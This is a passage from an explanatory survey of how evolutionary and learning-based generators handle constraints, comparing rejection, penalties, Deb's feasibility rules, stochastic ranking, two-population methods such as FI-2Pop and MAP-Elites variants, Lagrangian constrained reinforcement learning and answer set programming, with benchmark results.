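If no model solves a task, the final filter replaces it with its parent, which prevents impossible tasks from accumulating. A task that every model fails does not help the program choose between models, but it still takes up one of the 250 places. If the cause is a mistake in the marking code, a better model will not solve it either. The experiment in the table did not include a version of AC/DC without this filter, so the filter's separate contribution is unknown. In a human study, three experts examined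 47 of the generated tasks and judged the task correct in 97.8% of their ratings. This suggests that few broken tasks get past all the checks, but it cannot show how many good tasks the checks discard.

AC/DC uses direct instructions to make its tasks harder rather than relying on drift, but the difficulty still depends on what the models can do. In a run where the only instructions were "harder" and "different", most of the early changes made tasks harder. By generation 45, only 23 of 71 new tasks were harder versions and 48 were different ones. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models had reached the limit of their abilities.

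They also compared AC/DC with a version whose tasks never changed. Eight models reached a coverage of 67.93 with changing tasks and 64.31 with fixed ones, but for three models there was almost no difference. The figures for fixed tasks come from the models at generation 5, just before the tasks first changed. The researchers assumed that the models would have stopped improving there, and did not run the fixed version for all 50 generations.

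### What the current solvers cannot show

When no current solver can complete a task, the task may be impossible or just too hard for now. POET accepts tasks on which an agent makes some progress. PINSKY tests tasks with an outside program, whose planning ability then sets the maximum difficulty. AC/DC returns to the parent task, so the larger model can propose something similar later, when the models may have improved. However, merging mainly recombines abilities the starting models already have, so some solvable tasks will remain unsolved for the entire run. The limits on solve rates that developers use when training language models also depend on what the current model can do.

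AC/DC also cuts off every answer at 512 tokens (a few hundred words), so a task that needs a longer answer counts as impossible, whatever the models know. The limit also acted as a criterion for the models, because it favoured those that give short answers. When the researchers imposed a similar limit on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, AC/DC's lead in coverage over a single larger model grew by an average of 4.25 points with three models and 5.70 with eight.

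None of these criteria tests whether a task is harmless. A request for a convincing phishing email is coherent, can be novel, and is easy for many language models. AC/DC's filters would accept it if the larger model did not refuse to write it. A criterion based on solvability can start accepting a harmful task just when it becomes dangerous. For example, it excludes the task of writing working attack software while no model in the population can do it, and accepts the task as soon as one model can.

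## Is it better to penalise violations or to reject them?

POET deletes a course on which the agent scores 49 points, one short of the minimum, just as it deletes a course on which the agent scores nothing. The alternative to rejecting a candidate is to keep it and lower its score:

F(x) = f(x) − λ · v(x)

Here f(x) is the candidate's ordinary score and v(x) is the size of its violation, which is zero for a feasible candidate. The multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of violation. Rejection, which researchers in evolutionary computation also call the death penalty, acts like an infinite λ.

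A penalty of this kind needs both a weight and a measure of how badly the constraint is violated. "No path leads to the exit" is a yes-or-no condition, but a program can turn it into a number, v, by finding the fewest wall squares that must be removed to open a path. A maze with v = 1 would become solvable if the right wall square were removed.

The amount by which a solution breaks a constraint can be a misleading measure of how hard it is to fix. Michalewicz, in *Heuristic Methods for Evolutionary Computation Techniques*, gives the example of packing the most valuable items into a knapsack that holds a weight of 99. Two selections have equal value, but one weighs 100 and the other 105. The lighter one may consist of five items that weigh 20 each, so fixing it means removing a fifth of the load. The heavier one may contain an item of weight 6 that is worth almost nothing, and removing that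 item brings the weight to exactly 99.

### What penalties do to the limit x ≤ 10

Suppose a candidate is a single number x, the constraint is x ≤ 10, and the score is f = x. Above 10, the program subtracts a penalty of λ(x − 10)² from the score. This penalty is tiny just over the limit. With λ = 1, moving from 10 to 10.1 raises the score by 0.1 and the penalty by only 0.01. The penalised score peaks where a further increase in x adds as much penalty as score, so 2λ(x − 10) = 1 and x = 10 + 1/(2λ). That is 10.5 for λ = 1 and 10.01 for λ = 50. No finite λ brings it down to 10, so a search that finds the candidate with the highest penalised score always ends over the limit.

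A penalty in direct proportion to the violation, λ(x − 10), solves this problem if λ is greater than 1, because even the smallest step over the limit then costs more than it gains. With a different score, however, it can fail far more badly. Take f = x² and a penalty of 25(x − 10):

| x | Score x² | Penalty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 12.5 | 156.25 | 62.5 | 93.75 |
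| 15 | 225 | 125 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

The score has a local maximum at x = 10, since small steps in either direction lower it, but every x above 15 scores higher. A weak search that changes x a little at a time stops at 10, which is within the limit, while a strong search that makes larger jumps or tries many more values gets past 15 and violates the limit. A designer who tested this penalty only with the weak search would conclude that it worked.

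Raising λ increases how far x must go past the limit before a violation scores better than staying within it. The penalised score x² − λ(x − 10) exceeds 100, the score at the limit, for every x above both 10 and λ − 10, so λ = 100 works only up to x = 90. If x can never exceed 50, any λ above 60 is enough. A fixed penalty is therefore safe only if the designer knows how much a violation can gain anywhere the search can reach. That is easy to work out for one number, but rarely possible for programs or simulated environments.

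### Setting the price

Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, tested penalties on the standard engineering problem of finding the cheapest welded beam design that satisfies five constraints. Each of 50 runs evaluated about 40,000 designs. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, 13 runs never found a feasible design, and only three came within 10% of the lowest known cost. With much larger penalties, all 50 runs found feasible designs, but most ended more than 50% above the lowest known cost. The first feasible design had such an advantage over the rest that its descendants took over the population before the search found a better one.

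One rule of thumb for avoiding both problems, reported by Michalewicz, is to set the penalty just high enough that no infeasible candidate scores best. This rule is hard to follow because the designer would need to know in advance how well the best feasible and infeasible candidates score. Researchers have tried three main ways of setting λ.

A static penalty uses the same penalty coefficients throughout the run. In one version that Michalewicz describes, each constraint has its own set of coefficients, with larger coefficients for larger violations. Five constraints with four levels of violation each therefore require 20 coefficients.

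A dynamic penalty rises during the run, for example as λ(t) = (C · t)^α, where t is the generation number and C and α are constants. The search can explore freely at first and has to satisfy the constraint later. But it may move so far from the feasible region early on that it cannot return. In the x² example with x between 0 and 50, a low early penalty draws the search to 50. Once λ has risen to 80, the point x = 50 scores −700, far below the 100 points at x = 10. But x = 49 scores −719, so a search that takes small steps stays at 50 and starts to move back only when λ passes 100. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (Rahimi, Gandomi and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the known faults of dynamic penalties, with which the search sometimes ends at an infeasible candidate or at a feasible one far from the best.

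An adaptive penalty adjusts its weight, λ, according to what the search finds. In a method that Michalewicz attributes to Bean and Hadj-Alouane, the program checks the top-scoring candidate from each of the last k generations. If all k were infeasible, it multiplies λ by a constant, and if all were feasible, it divides λ by a different constant. Otherwise, it leaves λ unchanged. The designer has to choose k and the two constants instead of λ.

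### Letting feasible candidates always win

Deb removed the price altogether. His method picks parents by comparing candidates in pairs, using three rules:

1. A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
2. Between two feasible candidates, the one with the better score wins.
3. Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The rules do not trade score against violation, so there is no λ to set. In the x² example, every x up to 10 ranks above every x greater than 10, however strong the search is. The rules can also save computation, because the program does not need to score infeasible candidates.

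The third rule, on how to compare two infeasible candidates, matters more than it may seem. An older method by Powell and Skolnick also ranks every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, but it compares infeasible candidates by score and penalty combined. Deb tried both methods on a problem where only about 0.7% of the search space is feasible. The older method, with λ = 1, found no feasible candidate in 11 of 50 runs. Those runs got stuck at an infeasible point near where the score would be best without constraints. Deb's rules found a feasible candidate in all 50 runs. Both methods used the same encoding and the same way of combining parents, so the difference very probably comes from how they compare infeasible candidates.

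The results for the welded beam are harder to interpret. With the new rules, all 50 runs came within 0.1% of the lowest known cost, but Deb had also switched the encoding from bit strings to real numbers, added mutation and allowed more evaluations. When he used the rules with the original bit strings, no run came within 50% of the lowest cost, which is worse than the best runs with λ = 1. On another problem, with 38 constraints, nine of 50 bit-string runs found no feasible candidate. The rules give the search a direction, but the encoding and mutations must also allow it to move that way.

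### Ranking with an element of chance

Under Deb's rules, an infeasible candidate right beside the best solution loses to any feasible candidate, however poor. In *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, Runarsson and Yao (2000) looked for a method between these rules and a penalty. They observed that when a program selects candidates by rank, λ matters only if it changes their order. If a sealed maze scores 10 points and an open one scores 6, the sealed maze's penalty affects the ranking only by being above or below 4. A designer can therefore control the ranking directly instead of looking for the right λ.

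Stochastic ranking puts the candidates in a random order, then goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. If both neighbours are feasible, it compares them by score. Otherwise, it compares them by score with probability P and by the size of their violations with probability 1 − P. Setting P to 0 puts every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, much as Deb's rules do, and setting it to 1 ignores the constraints.

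Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 benchmark problems, with 30 runs on each. They also ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a dynamic penalty.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Stochastic ranking, P = 0.45 | Found the best solution in all 30 runs on six problems |
| Stochastic ranking, P = 0 | Worse than P = 0.45 on six problems, about the same on seven |
| Stochastic ranking, P = 0.475 | Better than P = 0.45 on most problems, but only 6 of 30 runs on one problem found a feasible candidate |
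| Dynamic penalty | Worse than P = 0.45 on ten problems, equal on one, mixed on two |

Compared with P = 0, tolerating some infeasible candidates helps on about half of these problems and makes little difference on the rest. Runarsson and Yao suggest that infeasible candidates act as bridges between separate feasible regions.

The result for P = 0.475 shows how narrow the useful range of P can be. Suppose an infeasible candidate has a better score than all its neighbours but a larger violation, so it wins each comparison with probability P. The chance that it wins more than half of 200 comparisons is about 7% for P = 0.45 and about 22% for P = 0.475, so a small change in P makes a large difference to how many infeasible candidates rank highly. *A Generic Framework for Constrained Optimization Using Genetic Algorithms* (Venkatraman and Yen, 2005) cites the 6 runs out of 30 as a general drawback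 of stochastic ranking, but that figure comes from P = 0.475, not from the setting used for the main results.

*An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Wang et al., 2007) uses different selection rules depending on whether the population is all infeasible, mixed or all feasible. It reports results that match or beat stochastic ranking on 13 benchmarks. These benchmarks are all mathematical formulas, so the program can calculate every violation exactly. A generator of environments may have only a proxy check, and the same P may not suit it.

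### When feasible candidates are rare

Michalewicz considers rejection reasonable if feasible candidates make up a fair share of the search space and form a single region without gaps or hollows. Like a strict minimal criterion, rejection does not distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, so when feasible candidates are rare, the search is random until it finds the first one.

If a share p of all candidates is feasible, finding the first feasible one by random sampling and rejection takes 1/p attempts on average. For Deb's problem, with p = 0.7%, that is about 143 attempts, which is manageable. If one candidate in a million is feasible, it takes a million attempts on average, and the failed attempts do nothing to guide later ones. Giving every infeasible candidate the same penalty has the same weakness, since it doesn't distinguish between them either.

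Venkatraman and Yen split the search into two phases. Until the first feasible candidate appears, the program ignores the score and selects only for smaller violations. After that, it treats a good score and a small violation as two separate goals, and always keeps the best feasible candidate. All 50 runs on each of 11 benchmarks found feasible candidates. Each run used 50,000 evaluations, compared with 350,000 in the experiments of Runarsson and Yao.

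They also compared the second phase with a version in which feasible candidates always win. In these tests, 0.5% of the space was feasible, split into one to ten separate regions. The two versions did about equally well with a single region. With more regions, the version that always preferred feasible candidates needed more generations and found worse solutions, because it tended to stay in the first region it found. Other systems address this by keeping infeasible candidates in a separate population.

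Özer and Wolfert (2026), in *Preference-Based Constraint Handling for Multi-Objective Design-Decision Optimisation*, published in November 2026, propose a way to guide the search without softening the limit. The program divides each violation by a scale factor, so that a constraint in large units does not dominate, and adds the results to get a total violation v. It converts v into a guidance score that is 100 for a feasible design and falls as v grows. Feasible designs always rank above infeasible ones, and only their quality determines their order. The program ranks infeasible designs by a mixture:

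Φ = (1 − w) · quality + w · guidance

Both parts run from 0 to 100, and the designer chooses the weight w. The method selects the final design only from the feasible ones. If the search finds no feasible design, the method recommends none and does not relax the limit.

This differs from Deb's third rule because quality also counts among infeasible designs. With w = 0.5, a design with a quality of 90 and a guidance score of 40 gets 65. It beats a design with a quality of 50 and a guidance score of 70, which gets 60 even though it is closer to being feasible. Mixing the two scores can preserve promising designs that need only a small repair, but it resembles the older method that got stuck in Deb's experiment, and a small w could plausibly cause the same problem. Setting w to 1 would remove that risk and essentially restore Deb's rule. Özer and Wolfert explain the guidance method but give no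 benchmark results for it, so there is no evidence yet on which weights work.

### Learned penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, and it has its own form of adaptive penalty. In a constrained decision process, each action has a cost as well as a reward. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition. The aim is to find the policy π, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected total cost J_C(π) is no more than a limit d. The usual approach turns this into a problem with a multiplier:

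max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The designer chooses a cost limit d, such as two crashes per hundred attempts, which is easier to justify than a penalty per crash. Training alternates between updating the policy on reward minus cost times a penalty weight λ, and adjusting λ, which rises if the cost was above d and falls if it was below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as often the most practical way to train a policy under constraints.

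*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that the method reaches the best permitted policy in the limit of infinite data. For a finite run, the update rule itself gives a simple bound. Let c_k be the cost of attempt k and α the step size:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + α(c_k − d))

The average cost over K updates exceeds d by at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(αK), which follows from adding up the updates and noting that the maximum can only raise λ. If α is 0.01 and λ rises from 0 to 5 over 10,000 updates, the average is at most 0.05 over the limit. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves a bound of this form and concludes that the long-run average cost meets the limit, provided λ grows more slowly than the number of updates. That condition fails if no policy can meet the limit, because λ then keeps rising at a steady rate.

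The guarantee covers an average, so individual violations can still occur. A policy can crash in every attempt early in training and still meet the limit on average if it later crashes less often than the limit allows. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) and *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) also analyse average violations, over training steps and over episodes. Even a fully trained policy may concentrate its permitted cost in a few dangerous situations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the standard formulation, which limits the total cost of an attempt but does not guarantee safety at each moment. It proposes learning a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty can be higher where violations occur.

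A designer could train a language model to write tasks in the same way, with a cost of 1 for every invalid task and a limit of 0.05 on the average cost. Training would count as successful even if one task in 20 was invalid, and a hard constraint like the one in *Absolute Zero* would still have to remove the invalid tasks.

### Choosing between them

Rejection is the simplest choice when feasible candidates are common and quick to check. If one random candidate in five is feasible, the program needs five attempts on average for each usable one, and there is no penalty weight to set. When feasible candidates are too rare to find by random attempts, the search needs a graded measure of violation. Deb's rules guide the search toward feasibility without a penalty weight, and they work well if the feasible candidates form one connected region. If they form several separate regions, stochastic ranking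 or the method of Venkatraman and Yen is a better choice, because both let the search pass through infeasible candidates between regions.

A fixed penalty becomes riskier as the search gets stronger. In the x² example, the designer would have to reconsider λ every time the search used more samples or larger mutations. The same applies to any penalty on something that can also raise the score, such as the length of evolved programs. If feasible candidates always rank above infeasible ones, more search cannot make a violation worthwhile, although it can still find errors in the feasibility check.

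Whether a final candidate may violate a limit depends on how serious a single violation is. Some limits are worth exceeding if doing so saves enough money. In one of Özer and Wolfert's examples, the best design within a ten-day limit takes 8.8 days and costs €92,000, but an 11-day design costs only €55,000. Rejecting every design over ten days would hide an option the client might accept, so a penalty is appropriate. No saving makes up for breaking Özer and Wolfert's safety requirement, so designs that break it can guide the search but cannot be the final choice.

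Infeasible candidates can guide a search only if examining them is harmless. If a generated program might delete files when it runs, any measure of how badly it breaks the rule has to come from its code alone.

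## What is lost when invalid candidates are discarded?

Penalties, Deb's rules and stochastic ranking keep feasible and infeasible candidates in one population, where they compete for the same places. Some researchers instead let infeasible candidates breed in a separate population. They argue that discarding these candidates makes a search miss some of the best feasible ones.

Discarding infeasible candidates can remove the stepping stones between feasible ones. Suppose a wall runs right across a maze and must have exactly one gap. Moving the gap means filling the old one and opening a new one, and after either change alone the wall has no gap or two. A search that changes one square at a time and discards every infeasible maze can therefore never move the gap, so it never reaches the feasible mazes with the gap elsewhere. Larger mutations can sometimes make both changes at once, but if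 a mutation resets ten random squares in a 256-square maze, the chance that it includes both of the necessary squares is only about 1 in 725.

The best feasible candidates often lie at the edge of what the constraints allow. The hardest solvable maze may become unsolvable if one more square is walled off, and the cheapest acceptable machine part may have a failure risk just below the permitted maximum. Many mutations of such a candidate are infeasible, so a search that discards them loses much of its work near the edge. Keeping them lets the search approach the edge from both the feasible and infeasible sides.

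### Two populations that exchange offspring

Kimbrough, Lu and colleagues (2008), in *On a Feasible–Infeasible Two-Population (FI-2Pop) Genetic Algorithm for Constrained Optimization*, describe the best-known algorithm based on this argument. In each generation, FI-2Pop does the following:

1. It selects parents in the feasible population by their scores alone.
2. It selects parents in the infeasible population by the size of their violations alone.
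3. It breeds candidates only with others from the same population.
4. It tests every new candidate and puts it in the population where it belongs.

Like Deb's rules, FI-2Pop needs no penalty weight. It can also start without any feasible candidates. In one earlier application, it took more than 2,500 generations to find its first feasible candidate.

To see how the populations affect each other, Kimbrough and colleagues traced one run on a standard test problem called Yuan, which has three continuous variables, four yes-or-no variables and nine constraints. The goal is to minimise a function whose lowest value within the constraints is about 4.58. With 50 candidates in each population, the run came within about 0.5% of that value by generation 134 and practically reached it by generation 5,000.

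| Generations | Average violation in the infeasible population | Feasible offspring of infeasible parents, per generation | Infeasible offspring of feasible parents, per generation | Median cost in the infeasible population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 0.282 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,900–1,999 | 0.045 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.5 |
| 2,900–2,999 | 0.086 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| 4,900–4,999 | 0.013 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 5.2 |

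The infeasible population moved to the edge of the feasible region, and candidates crossed that edge in both directions throughout the run. The centres of the two populations also drew closer, mostly because the infeasible one moved. Its median objective value ended much nearer the optimum, although the program never selected infeasible candidates for low objective values. Kimbrough and colleagues attribute this to migration, because the feasible population gathered around the best solution early and its infeasible offspring joined the infeasible population with similar objective values.

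The run suggests how an infeasible population can preserve something useful. The best solution's combination of values for the four yes-or-no variables first appeared in the feasible population in generation 20 and then died out there. It appeared in the infeasible population in generation 26 and spread. A search with only the feasible population would have had to find the combination again.

The trace doesn't show that the second population improved the result, because there was no matching run without it. Kimbrough and colleagues cite their own earlier tests, in which FI-2Pop beat standard ways of handling constraints. They expect it to do badly when the best candidate lies well inside the feasible region, because breeding near the edge then contributes little and slows the search. If there are also fairly good candidates near the edge, the algorithm may settle on those, and discarding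 infeasible candidates might work better.

Infeasible candidates can be informative even if they never lead to a feasible one. In generation 236, the infeasible population contained a solution with a cost of 4.47, about 2% below that of the best feasible solution. It violated only one constraint, with a value of 4.87 against a limit of 4.64. A designer who can relax that limit can use this solution to estimate roughly how much doing so would reduce the cost.

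### Varied maps for a strategy game

A search confined to one island of feasible candidates may still find a good one, but it will struggle to find a varied collection. Confinement is therefore a bigger problem for novelty search than for a search for a single best solution. Penalizing infeasible candidates instead of discarding them is also awkward in novelty search, because a candidate's novelty depends on its distance from others, and it is unclear how to count the distance between a feasible candidate and an infeasible one.

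*Constrained Novelty Search* (Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, 2015) presents two adaptations of FI-2Pop, both of which select feasible candidates for novelty. Feasible-infeasible novelty search (FINS) selects infeasible candidates for smaller violations, so it should reach the nearest feasible region quickly. Feasible-infeasible dual novelty search (FI2NS) selects them for novelty compared only with other infeasible candidates, so it should spread out and find distant feasible regions.

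They tested both on maps for a strategy game, made of open tiles, blocked tiles, players' bases and resources. On a playable map, every base has an open path to every other base and to every resource. FINS measures the violation as:

v = u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (R · B)

Here B and R are the numbers of bases and resources, u_b is the number of missing connections between bases, and u_r is the number of missing connections between bases and resources. On a map with two bases and four resources, blocking off one resource breaks two of the eight connections between bases and resources, so v = 2/8 = 0.25. The measure doesn't depend on how thick the barrier is, so a map with a resource behind one blocked tile has the same v as a map with that resource behind four, although the second map needs more changes to become playable.

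Out of a million random maps of each size, 30,000 small maps (8 by 8 tiles), 852 medium maps (12 by 12) and 10 large maps (16 by 16) were playable. A starting population of 100 random large maps therefore contains a playable one in about one run out of a thousand.

Liapis and colleagues compared their methods with minimal criteria novelty search, which gives every infeasible map a score of zero and therefore soon eliminates it. They ran each method 50 times for 100 generations, with 100 maps in total. They measured diversity as the average share of tiles that differ between two playable maps at the end of a run.

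| Maps and operator | Method | Runs that found a playable map | Playable maps at the end of those runs | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, mostly crossover | Minimal criterion | 43 | 94.7 | 0.299 |
| | FINS | 50 | 50.1 | 0.418 |
| | FI2NS | 50 | 47.5 | 0.481 |
| Large, mostly crossover | Minimal criterion | 7 | 85.9 | 0.176 |
| | FINS | 50 | 48.9 | 0.361 |
| | FI2NS | 30 | 44.1 | 0.293 |
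| Large, mutation only | Minimal criterion | 50 | 31.8 | 0.540 |
| | FINS | 50 | 16.1 | 0.544 |
| | FI2NS | 50 | 15.2 | 0.523 |

With crossover, discarding infeasible maps greatly worsened the results. On large maps, search with the minimal criterion found a playable map in only 7 of 50 runs, while FINS found one in all 50. When the minimal criterion succeeded, it produced more playable maps than FINS, but they were much more alike.

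In these results, infeasible maps may have helped the search find its first playable map, reach further islands from it, or both. Liapis and colleagues also ran a version that separates these effects by putting one hand-made playable map into each starting population, so no method had to search for its first. On large maps with crossover, diversity was then 0.274 for the minimal criterion, 0.360 for FINS and 0.431 for FI2NS. Infeasible maps therefore still helped when the search started with a playable map, as expected from the islands argument.

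With mutation alone, the advantage of the two-population methods almost disappeared. All three methods found playable large maps in every run and reached similar diversity, though FINS found its first one in generation 6 on average instead of generation 20. For the minimal criterion, replacing crossover with mutation raised diversity from 0.176 to 0.540, a far larger gain than either two-population method achieved with crossover. Much of the apparent loss from discarding infeasible maps was therefore due to crossover, which mostly recombines tiles that the parents already have. The diversity measure also favours mutation, since it compares maps tile by tile and mutation changes tiles directly.

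The benefit of keeping infeasible maps also depended on the share of offspring that came from feasible parents and on population size. In the runs above, feasible parents always produced at least half of the offspring. Without this rule, FI2NS with crossover ended its runs on large maps with an average of 1.2 playable maps instead of 44.1. With 20 or 50 maps in total, FINS was significantly more diverse than the minimal criterion in 1 of 12 comparisons, and FI2NS in 3 of 12. Half of a small population is probably too few maps to search either region well. Liapis and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the shape of the feasible space and on the operators.

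### A second population in every cell

Quality-diversity search needs infeasible candidates for the same reason, but designers can choose where in relation to its grid to keep them. In *Talakat*, Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2018) evolved levels for "bullet hell" games, in which the player must dodge a very large number of bullets. Each level is a short script that defines spawners, invisible objects that release bullets or further spawners. Spawners that release spawners can start a chain reaction, and some scripts created millions of them in a fraction of a second. Plain MAP-Elites failed because simulating those levels took so long that the search made little progress.

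Khalifa and colleagues set two constraints. A level must stay below a maximum number of spawners, and it must show at least 10 bullets in more than half of its frames. Without the second constraint, an empty level would get the maximum score, because a feasible level is scored on how long a simulated player survives.

Their algorithm, Constrained MAP-Elites, also gives every cell of the grid a feasible and an infeasible population. The grid has 11 × 11 × 11 cells, which sort levels by how often the player changes movement, how many bullets come close and how widely the bullets spread. The program picks a cell at random, breeds new levels from it and simulates each one to determine its cell and population. A cell holds up to 50 levels, and when it overflows, the program removes the worst infeasible levels first. Once a cell has 50 feasible levels, it keeps no infeasible ones, so as more cells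 fill with feasible levels, the search has fewer infeasible levels that could lead to new feasible ones.

The infeasible population also differs from FI-2Pop's in its selection score, which multiplies the player's survival by the share of frames with bullets. This score favours adding bullets to an empty level, but it does not directly favour removing spawners from a level that has too many.

Nine 24-hour runs, each with a simulated player of different skill, produced levels that the player could survive. One run found far fewer than the rest, and the researchers could not explain why. Because they added the constraints and the infeasible populations together, it is unclear whether the infeasible populations contributed anything. A cap on spawners that stopped each runaway simulation early might have been enough on its own.

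FI-MAP-Elites keeps feasible and infeasible candidates in two complete grids, so a feasible candidate can never replace an infeasible one. It takes parents from the two grids in turn and moves offspring between grids when their feasibility changes, as described in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2023). That paper applies the method to floor plans with seven constraints, including that each room must be in one piece and every indoor route at least half a metre wide. Each cell of the infeasible grid keeps the plan closest to meeting all seven. Because the grid separates plans by shape, it preserves many kinds of near misses. According to *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019), a survey, most earlier work had ignored variety among infeasible candidates.

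A grid can also record constraint violations. In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) made each constraint an axis of the grid, divided into five ranges from no violation to a violation above 1. The finished grid shows the best score found at each combination of violations, much like the near miss in the Yuan run but for every constraint at once.

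The program was poor at finding feasible solutions. On 18 benchmark problems with ten variables, one configuration found a feasible solution in all 25 runs on five problems, in some runs on another five, and in none on the remaining eight. The best specialised algorithm succeeded in every run on all 18. One likely reason is that the program picks parents from all occupied cells with equal probability, and few cells in the grid are feasible. With two inequality and two equality constraints, as in one of the benchmarks, only 4 of the 625 cells count as feasible. Fioravanzo and Iacca suggest that the search used too many evaluations on infeasible solutions. FI-MAP-Elites limits this problem by taking every second parent from the feasible grid.

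### When is an infeasible candidate worth keeping?

Feasible candidates are still hard to find in some common tasks. In *The Procedural Content Generation Benchmark* (2025), the final population of a genetic algorithm included at least one feasible candidate in 224 of 360 runs, while that of random search did so in only 32. For two of the games, Super Mario Bros and Lode Runner, the final populations consistently contained no feasible candidates.

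However, the benefit of a second population has to justify the extra evaluations. Kimbrough and colleagues count their 5,000 generations as equivalent to 10,000 generations of an ordinary algorithm because they evaluate two populations. A fair comparison gives the search that discards infeasible candidates the same total number of evaluations. Liapis and colleagues did this by fixing the total number of maps, and the two-population methods still performed better with crossover and 100 maps.

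The computation needed to keep invalid candidates also depends on how their violations are measured. FI-2Pop never needs the ordinary score of an infeasible candidate, only a measure of its violation. A program can measure the violation of a sealed maze without a simulation, so these mazes take little computation to keep. In *Talakat*, the program has to simulate a level to find out how many bullets it shows, so infeasible levels take as much computation as feasible ones, or more if they are full of spawners.

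Direct comparisons outside game maps are less clear. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues, 2021) evolved formulas to fit data under constraints such as "the output must never fall when this input rises". One algorithm discarded infeasible formulas and another kept them in a second population. Both found formulas that met the constraints, but the algorithms also represented formulas differently, so the study does not isolate the effect of the second population.

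A second population might also help because their check, though it never accepts a formula that breaks a constraint, can reject one that meets them all. The check calculates the range of a formula's output from the ranges of its inputs, and it treats each occurrence of an input as independent. For x − x, with x between 0 and 1, it gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. A second population would keep a wrongly rejected formula as a parent, and a mutation might turn it into an equivalent formula that passes.

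Several recent systems work without a population of infeasible candidates. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) describes a quality-diversity search over arrangements of objects in a robot's workspace, with a penalty for placing an object outside a 55 by 90 centimetre rectangle. The allowed positions form a single connected region, so there are no separate feasible regions to connect.

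*Evolutionary Level Repair* (2025) used evolution to repair 20 unplayable levels of Lode Runner, a game in which the player has to collect all the gold. But it excluded levels where the player could reach less than 30% of the gold, because they might have needed too many changes.

A language model that writes candidates can often repair them immediately. *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (Siper, Khalifa and Togelius, 2026) evolves Python programs that generate game levels. Each program must compile and complete at least three of five trial runs. If it fails, the language model receives the error and tries to correct the program. After four failed attempts, that generation scores zero. An error message identifies what to fix, whereas the violation score used in an evolutionary search only measures how far a candidate is from being feasible.

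Siper and colleagues are more lenient about the levels. They score a program by averaging the share of its levels that are fully valid, the levels' mean quality and their diversity. A program that mostly draws unplayable levels can therefore still become a parent, so the system keeps some stepping stones even though it discards broken programs.

Yiu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Markovian Framing of WaveFunctionCollapse for Procedurally Generating Aesthetically Complex Environments*, found a setting where avoiding infeasible candidates worked better than breeding them. Their maps had to contain a route of a set length, and only certain tiles could be adjacent. They compared a method that rules out incompatible tiles while it builds the map with FI-2Pop and a simple penalty. FI-2Pop and the penalty did noticeably worse at every route length, although the first method was also unreliable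 on the hardest tasks. Yiu and colleagues did not test a search that discards infeasible maps, so their result does not contradict the evidence from the strategy game. It suggests that breeding infeasible candidates is most useful for constraints that a generator cannot enforce during construction.

Safety is a more serious objection to keeping invalid candidates than the resources they use. Even if a program can measure violations without running dangerous candidates, FI-2Pop gathers its infeasible population just outside the limit, so many of the offspring will be borderline. If the safety check is a proxy, it is likely to misjudge these more often than candidates that are clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

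## Can a generator be built so that every output is valid?

The methods so far let the generator produce invalid candidates and handle them afterward. A constraint solver, which is a general-purpose search program, returns only valid levels. The designer specifies what a level may contain and which conditions it must meet, and the solver searches for levels that comply.

The wall-dividing procedure described earlier also produces only solvable mazes, but never one with a circular route. A solver can return any maze that meets the conditions. If no such maze exists, a solver that searches exhaustively can prove it, whereas an evolutionary search that finds nothing does not show whether one exists.

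### A maze in three rules

Smith and Mateas (2011), in *Answer Set Programming for Procedural Content Generation*, proposed describing game content in answer set programming, a language for stating logical rules. A designer who uses it writes down choices, definitions and prohibitions. Take a maze of 3 by 3 squares, with the start in the top left corner, the exit in the bottom right, and moves up, down, left and right. Given a list of the squares and their neighbours, a few lines are enough (`:-` means "if"):

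1. Choose the tiles: `{ wall(S) : free(S) }.` The solver may put a wall on any of the seven squares other than the start and the exit, which gives 128 possible mazes.
2. Define reachability: `reachable(start).` and `reachable(T) :- reachable(S), next(S,T), not wall(T).` The start is reachable, and so is every open square next to a reachable one.
3. Forbid failures: `:- not reachable(exit).` A rule with nothing before the `:-` excludes every maze that fits the description after it, which here means every maze with an unreachable exit.

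The third rule leaves 51 of the 128 mazes. None of these lines specifies how to build a maze or find a path, because the solver has its own search method. It usually works on unfinished mazes. Once it has put walls on both squares next to the start, the exit is out of reach whatever the other five squares contain, so it rejects all 32 mazes with those two walls without completing any of them. Many solvers also record which choices led to a failure and avoid the same combination later.

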